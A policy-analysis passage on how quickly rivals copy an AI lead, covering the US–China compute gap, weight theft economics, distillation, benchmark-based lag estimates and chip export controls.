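The article criticised scholars including Michael Horowitz, whose work on aircraft carriers emphasised how navies used them. He had written that it is not difficult to copy specific technologies, and had warned that closer links with commercial industry could make military technology "increasingly 'lootable'". He and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article in *Correspondence* (2019). Horowitz had argued in an earlier book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, that the main obstacles to adopting a major military innovation are its cost and the need to reorganise armed forces around it. Horowitz and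 the Gillis therefore disagree about how hard the equipment is to make, but agree that having a design is only a small part of having the capability.

Measuring the delay in years also exaggerates the Gillis' contrast between *Dreadnought* and the F-22. Britain took about two years to design and build *Dreadnought*, and Germany finished its first equivalent almost three years later. The United States chose the F-22's design in 1991 and brought the aircraft into service in 2005, and China's J-20 followed in 2017. The American lead was much longer in years but shorter relative to the original's development time. Imitation now takes longer partly because all advanced weapons take longer to develop.

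China has also made progress since 2019, building hundreds of J-20s and unveiling a second stealth fighter, the J-35. Production figures don't measure how well the aircraft would perform against American ones, but this progress makes it harder to argue that complexity will hold China back indefinitely.

### How the capacity to copy spreads

Rivals can acquire written knowledge easily, but they are slow to develop the capacity to use it. How long a lead lasts therefore depends heavily on what the rival can already do. For example, Germany already had most of what it needed to build a dreadnought, while Pakistan still had to train its weapon makers.

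A rival can sometimes buy part of the missing capacity. According to Gilli and Gilli, a spy ring told the Soviet Union how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union bought better machines and controls from Japanese and Norwegian companies, in breach of Western export rules. American officials blamed those sales for the quieter Soviet submarines that followed.

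Skills can also become part of the equipment. In the 1930s, laboratories that wanted to build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often needed someone who had trained with its inventor, Ernest Lawrence, at Berkeley, even though his group had published many papers about it. Companies now sell particle accelerators for industrial use. Dennis gives a similar account of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work. Manufacturers later built the procedure into a machine, and laboratories that bought one only had to train staff to operate it.

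## What is an AI lead made of, and how much of it is physical?

A country can be ahead in one part of AI and behind in another. RAND's model of economic competition has separate gaps for the quality of the technology, how widely an economy uses it, hardware and, in some versions, capital. The table divides a lead into smaller parts to show which ones another country could copy and which it would have to build, buy or train.

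| Part of the lead | Rival or nonrival | What another country needs to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Nonrival | A publication, a leak or its own discovery |
| Model weights | Nonrival | A copy of the file, or the means to train an equal model |
| Data | Nonrival | A copy, or its own collection |
| Researchers' skill | Rival | Years of training, or recruits from abroad |
| Chips | Rival | A willing seller, or its own factories |
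| Chip factories | Rival | Special machines, experienced staff and years of construction |
| Data centres | Rival | Land, money and builders |
| Electricity | Rival | Power stations and grid connections |
| Use across the economy | Mixed | Published methods, trained workers and reorganised firms |

Anyone with access to data can copy it, but choosing the right data takes skill. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes a small model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, that does about as well on several tests as xAI's Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Its developers achieved this by pruning the data, removing duplicates and selecting carefully.

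Wide use also depends partly on skill. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, thinks AI's effect on armed forces depends mainly on how well they absorb it. He compares a force that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw will not open. His comments appear in *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI.

### Who has the chips

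Analysts count AI chips in H100-equivalents. One unit is the processing power of an H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. Stanford HAI estimates that the world total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to 17.1 million.

About 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent, including chips made in China, has ended up in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. This lead of about seven to one is larger than Britain's lead over Germany in first-rate capital ships in 1898. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that figures based on verified Chinese systems are lower bounds, because little is known about China's computing infrastructure. But even if China had twice as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, the American lead would be more than three to one.

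Individual sites also differ in scale. Huawei, a leading Chinese maker of AI chips, has a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The United States depends on one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which manufactures almost every leading AI chip. China has more factories of its own for these chips, but they produce far less. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, partly because of American export controls.

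Chip factories take years to build. TSMC started work on its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024, about as long as the Manhattan Project took. Data centres can be built much faster. In 2024 xAI installed 100,000 chips in a disused factory in Memphis in about four months, although a new site usually takes longer. But large data centres still need a lot of hardware, money and power. According to Epoch AI, the one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has computing power equivalent to about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, cost about $35 billion and can draw 1.1 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

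### The memory shortage of 2026

A shortage of one component can delay the use of all the others. In 2026 the scarce component was high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To avoid reprocessing a whole conversation for each new token, it keeps intermediate results in memory, and these take up more space as the conversation gets longer.

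AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, use a lot of this memory because they keep rereading their earlier work. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, while human users used 1.4 trillion.

Downing warns that this demand could worsen an existing shortage of computer memory. Memory could also widen the American lead over China. Epoch AI estimates that without access to foreign memory, Huawei might make only about 1 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia by 2028.

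### A stolen file and a workforce

Suppose a spy steals a model with a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the file is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A line that carries a billion bits a second can transmit it in 8,000 seconds, or about two hours and 13 minutes.

Now suppose the spy's government wants to run 100,000 copies at once, each writing 35 tokens a second. Together they must write 3.5 million tokens a second, and the number of chips needed is

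chips = copies × tokens per second per copy ÷ tokens per second per chip.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates how fast the 3.4 million chips in Nvidia's newest large systems at the end of 2025 could run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters. If the model reads 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes, it could write about 20 billion tokens a second across all the chips. If it reads 128,000 for every 1,000, as in long programming tasks, it could write only about 500 million. The table applies these rates to a small and a large workforce. Its power figures assume 1,000 watts per chip and exclude cooling and other equipment.

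| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Tokens per second per chip | Chips for 100,000 copies | Chips for 100 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 5,900 | 600 (0.6 megawatts) | 600,000 (600 megawatts) |
| 128,000 | 147 | 24,000 (24 megawatts) | 24 million (24,000 megawatts) |

These numbers are probably too low for the best models. Epoch AI assumes that each parameter takes up half a byte, so the one-byte version in the example might need up to twice as many chips. Epoch also guesses that some of the leading American models are much larger than Kimi K2.6. But the government would not need to store 100,000 separate copies of the weights, because a rack of 72 chips can serve many conversations from one copy.

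Running around the clock, 100,000 copies of an AI agent would work as many hours a week as about 420,000 people with 40-hour jobs. Their output might not match that of 420,000 people, because agents work faster than people at many tasks but the quality of their work varies.

The theft would therefore be very valuable to a government that already had some chips. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so it could run 100,000 copies of such a model on a small part of its stock. At that scale, the weights would be harder for China to get than the chips. But while the weights determine the quality of each copy's work, physical equipment limits the number of copies. Running 100 million copies on long tasks would take about seven times as many of Nvidia's newest chips as the whole world had at the end of 2025.

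In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculate that the memory shipped from 2025 through 2027 could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models of autumn 2026. Running continuously, these agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

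### Does compute limit how much thinking a state can buy?

Some researchers regard AI as a new form of industrial power. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes measuring a nation's AI power partly in zettaFLOPS (billion trillion calculations a second) and partly by the number of advanced models it has. In the paper's model, a country's AI capacity grows until the country runs short of chips, electricity, water, data or skilled workers, so a country with plenty of chips may still have to wait for power lines.

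Clancy and Naugle compare this with air power. An air force needs good aircraft designs, but it also needs factories and airfields, which an enemy can bomb. Data centres are similarly exposed, and Iran has already targeted some with drones. The comparison is helpful, but Clancy and Naugle assume, without testing it, that more compute brings more national power.

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, explain how compute might replace scarce experts. They imagine a team of six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, who together produce one promising idea a year for breaking a code, so each idea costs more than $1 million. They estimate that AI agents could generate and test a thousand new algorithms for a few hundred dollars, or less than a dollar each. At those prices, the agents would be worth using even if each attempt had only a millionth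 of the human team's chance of success.

This reasoning applies only where answers are easy to check and each new attempt has a fresh chance of success. A model that lacks some necessary idea may fail in the same way however many times it tries. For problems that meet both conditions, a state with more chips can make more attempts.

More compute could also have sudden effects in a contest between two sides. Pruet and colleagues point out that some military moves look attractive until one works out their consequences many steps ahead. A side that can plan ten steps ahead could set traps for a side that can plan only eight. This argument is theoretical, and nobody has measured how much compute each extra step would take in a real campaign.

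Pruet and colleagues suggest that governments track "National Inference Compute", the sustained rate at which a country can deliver tokens or other useful output at a given quality. This is better than counting chips because it measures how much work the chips can do. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power grew only 2.6 times. Memory and the connections between chips account for much of the difference, so a count in zettaFLOPS would have missed it.

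The measure would be difficult to use. Epoch AI estimates that the same chips running Kimi K2.6 produce forty times as many tokens with short texts as with long ones, so two countries could compare totals only if they agreed on a standard task. They would also have to agree on what counts as equal quality. OpenAI has a commercial interest in persuading governments that compute is vital. Jason Pruet helped write both OpenAI's paper and the one on codebreaking, so the two are not independent support for the idea.

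The opposing position is that compute limits a state less and less, because the same quality of thinking keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of performance on five tests has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. If this continued, a country with a seventh of America's compute would need about nine months to run as many agents of today's quality as America can run now. This assumes that the country could obtain an equally good model and that its costs fell as fast. Some of the savings come from better chips, which it might not be able to buy.

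Falling AI prices have not left chips idle so far. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows about 3.4 times a year, while the number of tokens people use grows about 10 times. The token estimate is less certain because it mixes large and small models, but it suggests that people give AI more work as prices fall.

Falling costs also help the leader. If both countries can run 13 times as many agents next year, the ratio between them is still seven to one. That ratio matters less over time for tasks that need a fixed amount of thinking, such as finding the flaw in a particular cipher, because falling costs will eventually let a country with few chips find the answer too. But if a state needs to plan further ahead than an opponent or produce more than a competitor, the ratio continues to matter however cheap tokens become, and an AI lead is much like an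 ordinary industrial lead.

### A lead that governments do not own

Private firms built many of Britain's dreadnoughts, but the government ordered and owned them. The American government also owned its atomic bombs. In AI, companies own the most important machines and the best models, and develop them mainly for private customers.

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which develop leading models, together used 20 to 30 percent of the total in 2025. Their share may rise, since Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

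Private money lets a country build a lead without paying for it through taxes, which is how Britain had to pay for its fleet. The American defence department planned to spend about $140 billion on research, development and testing in 2025. In a rough comparison, Pruet and colleagues put the largest American cloud companies' spending on AI infrastructure that year at several hundred billion dollars. Much of that infrastructure serves ordinary customers, so the spending is not equivalent to military research, but a government could gain a great deal from access to the equipment.

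A government can buy access to the most powerful AI models, but access is not automatic. In late 2025, Generous and colleagues, who work at or with the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, wrote that the American defence establishment had little ability to use these models for many important purposes. They blamed a lack of suitable computers and slow purchasing rules, and thought China's companies and armed forces worked together much more closely than America's did.

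A government can also use the law. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the American government require a company to fill its orders before those of other customers. Seizing a company would be harder. When President Truman took over the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made him give them back. A government that seized an AI company would get its weights and any data centres it owned, but the researchers could resign and take their skill elsewhere.

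Pruet and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, "Compute Mobilization Latency", the time from a government's decision to use computing for a national purpose until the capacity is ready. A country whose chips belong to many companies might have far more compute than its opponent but less available in the first weeks of a crisis.

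## How quickly do rivals reproduce AI capabilities?

America's lead of about seven to one over China in AI chips has so far given its companies a lead of only a few months in the quality of their public models. On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model to date. It equalled a score that an American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 64 days earlier, as Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

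### How evaluators measure the lag

Evaluators usually measure the lag by scoring a follower's best model and finding how much earlier a leading model first did as well. The result depends on which tests they use and what they count as a match.

Raschka measures the lag of open-weight models on the Progress Index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. He counts the days since a publicly available closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private, first scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days at release to 93 by 3 December, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. A model's lag is therefore shortest on the day it is released. A follower that released a new model every 60 days, each 64 days behind on arrival, would be 94 days behind on average. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. On Artificial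 Analysis's separate Intelligence Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models lagged the leading model by an average of four months on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This is a lenient standard, because an open-weight model counted as level if it came out ahead in as few as 5 percent of the random resamplings used to estimate the error in the scores. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months. The open-weight models were also 8 points behind on average. Epoch AI finds that the leading score has risen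 by 14 points a year since late 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight and most leading American models are closed, so comparing the two countries gives similar results to comparing open and closed models. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models were an average of 7 months behind American ones from 2023 to 2025, and the gap ranged from 4 to 14 months. It was widest just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

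The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), borrows a method from psychological testing. It assumes that a model of capability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. In April 2026, it gave DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, a score of 800 on the resulting scale, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points roughly triples the odds of success, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies them by about 14. On a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

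A later report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), found that a Chinese model released in June was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of the previous December. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the same model on hacking tasks. It found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

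| Evaluator | Follower | Date or period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese model | 2023–2025 | 7 on average |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model | January–May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter standard |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, hacking only | June 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December 2026 | 3 |

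### Why benchmark gaps can mislead

DeepSeek's own results put V4 about two months behind the leading American models, not eight. The difference comes mainly from the choice of tests. The table gives some of CAISI's scores, in percent.

| Benchmark | Access | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | Public | 100 | 97 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Public | 96 | 90 |
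| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 81 | 74 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 71 | 32 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Not public | 79 | 46 |
| PortBench (translating programs) | Not public | 78 | 44 |

Both models score close to the maximum on the mathematics test, so it could not show a large gap even if one existed. Developers can also tune their models to public tests, or accidentally train on the questions. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, and suspects that open-weight developers tune more aggressively. Such tuning cannot be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek V4 also did badly on the public hacking test, which DeepSeek had not featured in its own report.

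CAISI's estimate of an eight-month American lead is probably a better guide to unfamiliar work than DeepSeek's figure of two months. CAISI is a US government agency and so might be expected to exaggerate the lead, but it chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond.

Measuring the gap in percentages is even less useful than measuring it in months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (October 2026) put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri wrote in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that it shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. Abiri cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which compared ratings from a website where visitors vote for the better of two chatbot answers. If the leader is rated 1,400, a rival rated 2 percent lower should still win about 46 percent of the votes. Visitors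 could therefore hardly tell the two apart on the questions they happened to ask, but the models could still have differed substantially at difficult work.

A follower can also be much further behind in one field than in another. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind on the Progress Index when its weights were released in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The strongest American models turned about 20 of them into attacks that could run any code the attacker wanted, while Kimi K3 turned none. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

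All these comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released. If an American company uses a model privately for three months before selling access to it, and a Chinese company matches it four months after that, the true lag is seven months. Chinese companies may hold models back too, so the true lag differs from the public one by the difference between the two delays. Nobody outside the companies can measure that difference, but American companies probably wait longer, which would make their lead larger than it appears. Epoch AI points out that leading closed developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, while Moonshot and DeepSeek attract users by publishing their best work.

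### Methods, people and cheaper training

The easiest way to catch up is to read what others have published. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind almost all of today's language models, for anyone to use. The leading American companies now reveal much less about how they train their models, but Chinese developers often publish detailed papers along with their model weights. Other followers learn from these papers, and the leaders can too.

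When a company releases a product, it shows rivals that its method works, even if it keeps the method secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It hid most of that reasoning from users and did not explain how it had trained the models. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, 130 days later. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explained that the company had trained the model by giving it problems with checkable answers and rewarding correct ones. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of using answers from OpenAI's models, so R1 may not have been entirely independent work. DeepSeek's published method then let other developers train their own reasoning models.

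Researchers who change jobs take with them skills that papers leave out. In early 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, hired Wu Yonghui, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, to lead its basic AI research. Slater similarly brought his knowledge of Arkwright's spinning machines to Rhode Island. But hiring from American companies cannot fully explain how rivals reproduce AI capabilities. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of about 200 DeepSeek researchers and found that more than half had studied and worked only in China.

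Followers also need less compute than the leader did. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold saving each year. Epoch AI's figures for two models fit this estimate. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, less than a sixth as many, and scored higher on the Capabilities Index. The saving was 2.9-fold a year. This comparison can overstate a follower's savings, because it leaves out the compute that another company spent on any model whose answers the follower used.

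### Learning from a rival's answers

A developer distils a stronger model by sending it many questions, keeping the good answers, and training its own model to produce similar ones. DeepSeek did this openly with R1, using about 800,000 examples to improve smaller models that other companies had published. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, solved 73 percent of the problems from a 2024 mathematics contest. When DeepSeek instead put a model of the same size through a long training run using R1's own method of trial and reward, it solved only 47 percent.

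A rival can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, which can be cheap to buy. At $25 per million tokens, 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost $100,000. Codebreakers and bomb designers could keep their work hidden, but a company that sells access to an AI model has to show customers the model's output. Soviet experts spent years training China's steelworkers, but an AI model can quickly supply millions of worked examples, even to a customer its owner would refuse to teach.

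Distillation does not usually take a follower beyond the model it copies, and the follower still needs a good model of its own to start from. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, calls Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled" and thinks it probably does better on benchmarks than in practical use. He guesses that it was about six months behind overall, but closer in the later stages of training than in pre-training. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain Kimi K3's poor results in hacking. This is plausible, because the public versions of American models have safeguards that block many hacking requests, which leaves a rival with fewer examples to collect.

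On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competing models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July.

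The two sides also disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Each account suits the side it comes from, since the first treats Chinese progress as a kind of theft and the second credits Chinese engineers.

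The second account is more convincing. Distillation does not explain why DeepSeek could train its models so cheaply, and Chinese companies have published useful methods of their own. But distillation could account for several months of catching up, particularly on benchmarks. Stricter American controls may show how much it contributes. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that a crackdown on distillation, together with chip shortages, could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released two months after the advisory, was only 64 days behind, but Moonshot had probably done much of its training before the advisory.

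### Separate discoveries

Rivals sometimes develop the same capability independently. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing models they had not released. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies said they had told the US government first, would keep their methods secret, and saw no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

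GCHQ had public-key cryptography to itself for two to six years, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was the sole holder of this discovery long enough to announce it alone. Both companies had strong models, access to the same published mathematics, and an obvious reason to look for such weaknesses.

The case is weaker evidence about China, because Anthropic and OpenAI are near-equals in the same country and both have far more compute than any Chinese developer. Neither company named any algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether they found the same flaw. But every other developer learned from the announcement that such a search can succeed, much as Stalin learned from Hiroshima that a bomb would work. If the usual lags hold, Chinese models could be good enough to repeat the search during 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI have both brought forward to the first half of that year their own move to newer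 encryption standards, which the weaknesses do not affect.

### How fast copying and a lasting lead can coexist

Abiri concludes from the speed of catch-up that an AI advantage disappears within months, so a country gains nothing lasting by sacrificing safety to get ahead. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) show in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why this does not follow. When training becomes more efficient, a developer with few chips can reach a capability that only the leader could reach before, which they call the access effect. But the leader can apply the same improvement to its larger stock of chips and reach a capability that nobody had before, which they call the performance effect.

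Suppose the leader has seven times as much compute as the follower. Suppose also that each side's stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, the recent growth rate of the world's stock, and that each side gets three times as much out of each chip every year. Each side's effective compute (its chips multiplied by how efficiently it uses them) then grows about tenfold a year.

| Effective compute | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years |
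|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 7 | 70 | 700 |
| Follower | 1 | 10 | 100 |

If the leader has R times as much compute and effective compute grows g times a year, the follower's lag in years is

lag = log R / log g.

If the leader has seven times the follower's effective compute (R = 7) and effective compute grows tenfold a year for both (g = 10), the follower lags by 0.85 years, or about ten months. It reproduces everything the leader can do today within that time, but while R and g stay the same, it remains ten months behind with a seventh of the leader's effective compute.

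Keeping methods secret would not lengthen the follower's lag by much. If the follower learned of each efficiency improvement six months late, it would fall about three months further behind, because its stock of chips would keep growing in the meantime.

Most of the measured lags are shorter than ten months. Several American companies split their country's compute and use much of it to serve customers instead of training new models, so the largest Chinese developers may be at less of a disadvantage than the national totals suggest. Distillation and benchmarks that overstate Chinese models' capabilities would also shorten the measured lag. Used in reverse, the formula implies that a leader eight months ahead has 4.6 times as much effective compute as the follower, and one three months ahead has 1.8 times as much.

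The lag can shrink even when the follower is not gaining. If the leader has seven times the follower's effective compute, the follower is ten months behind when effective compute grows tenfold a year, but seven months behind when it grows thirtyfold. Mowshowitz makes this point about Kimi K3, which was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, "but the months are denser now". Faster growth could also explain the narrower gap in hacking that UK AISI found. UK AISI warns that its result does not show whether open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two American models made in April 2026.

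Wider access to a given AI capability matters most where that level of ability is enough to do harm. UK AISI treats the lag as the time defenders have to fix their systems before the same abilities reach people whom no company can monitor or cut off. By then the abilities may also be cheaper. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models at advertised prices, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4, though DeepSeek V4 did not get as far.

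The performance effect matters more when the leader's newest model competes with the follower's newest. The follower may also lack the chips to run its model widely. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity.

### Months compared with four years

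The American nuclear monopoly lasted just over four years, about six times as long as an eight-month lag and sixteen times as long as a three-month lag. The difference is smaller relative to the pace of development, since the Manhattan Project took three and a half years. By Raschka's dates, Anthropic took 84 days to get from the level that Ergo matched to the level that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind in December. In both cases the follower was roughly one round of development behind.

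After the Soviet Union built an atomic bomb, the United States developed the hydrogen bomb and kept that lead for three years. An AI leader gets a similar series of monopolies, each lasting only months.

A nuclear monopoly of only a few months would have been of little use to the United States in 1945. If it had lasted eight months, it would have ended in March 1946, when the country had at most nine bombs and few aircraft able to carry them. By contrast, an AI company with enough chips can run thousands of copies of a new model on the day training ends.

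## Can a leading state or company keep AI capabilities from spreading?

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to hold back Chinese AI developers by restricting exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, but those developers have stayed within months of the American leaders. A leader can also guard its model weights, keep its methods secret and decline to publish finished models. A single failure does more harm with some of these measures than with others. If one chip in twenty gets past an export control, the rival still lacks the other nineteen, but a thief who copies a file of weights once has the whole model.

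### Chip factories

Chip makers print the smallest circuits with machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and the Dutch government has not let it send any to China. American controls therefore depend on other governments. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the Netherlands and Japan, which also makes chip equipment, as unwilling participants that still resist parts of the controls.

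China is trying to build such machines itself. Reuters reported in *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West in AI chips* (2025) that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype. It produced the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for that was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

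Chinese chips are improving, but factories cannot make enough of them. Huawei's next AI chip, the Ascend 960, is due in 2027 and will still trail Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times (2026), in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese manufacturer was yet producing it in volume, though Huawei was shipping some under its own brand without naming the source.

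Huawei has also used foreign factories through intermediaries. Citing government sources, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million processors for Huawei's AI chips this way. American rules now presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip unless the factory shows otherwise. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 gives factories fewer ways to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

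### Finished chips

American policy on finished chips has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chip exports. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally withdraw it until November 2026. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that in the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies.

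In January 2026 the United States also began to consider licences for selling China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip from the same generation as the H100. It approved ten Chinese buyers. But by then the Chinese government wanted to depend less on American technology, and it limited the imports itself. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each buyer's American allowance was thought to be as high as 100,000 chips, and that China required most of them to stay outside the mainland. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) adds that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 by November, while around 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

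Those 600,000 chips would have added about 30 percent to the computing power China had at the end of 2025. Beijing apparently thought it worth giving that up, at least for a time, to guarantee customers for its own chip makers. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect the policy to secure those customers. Chinese experts told the state-run newspaper Global Times, in *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), that American pressure could speed up the shift to Chinese chips. However, if Nvidia's products disappear, Huawei and its Chinese competitors will dominate the market even if they make few chips, so a 90 percent share would not mean that China has plenty of them.

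A Chinese company can use chips without importing them by sending its data to a data centre in Malaysia or Thailand and training a model there. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2026) presented the November rule as a way to stop such remote use from defeating the controls on physical shipments. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company.

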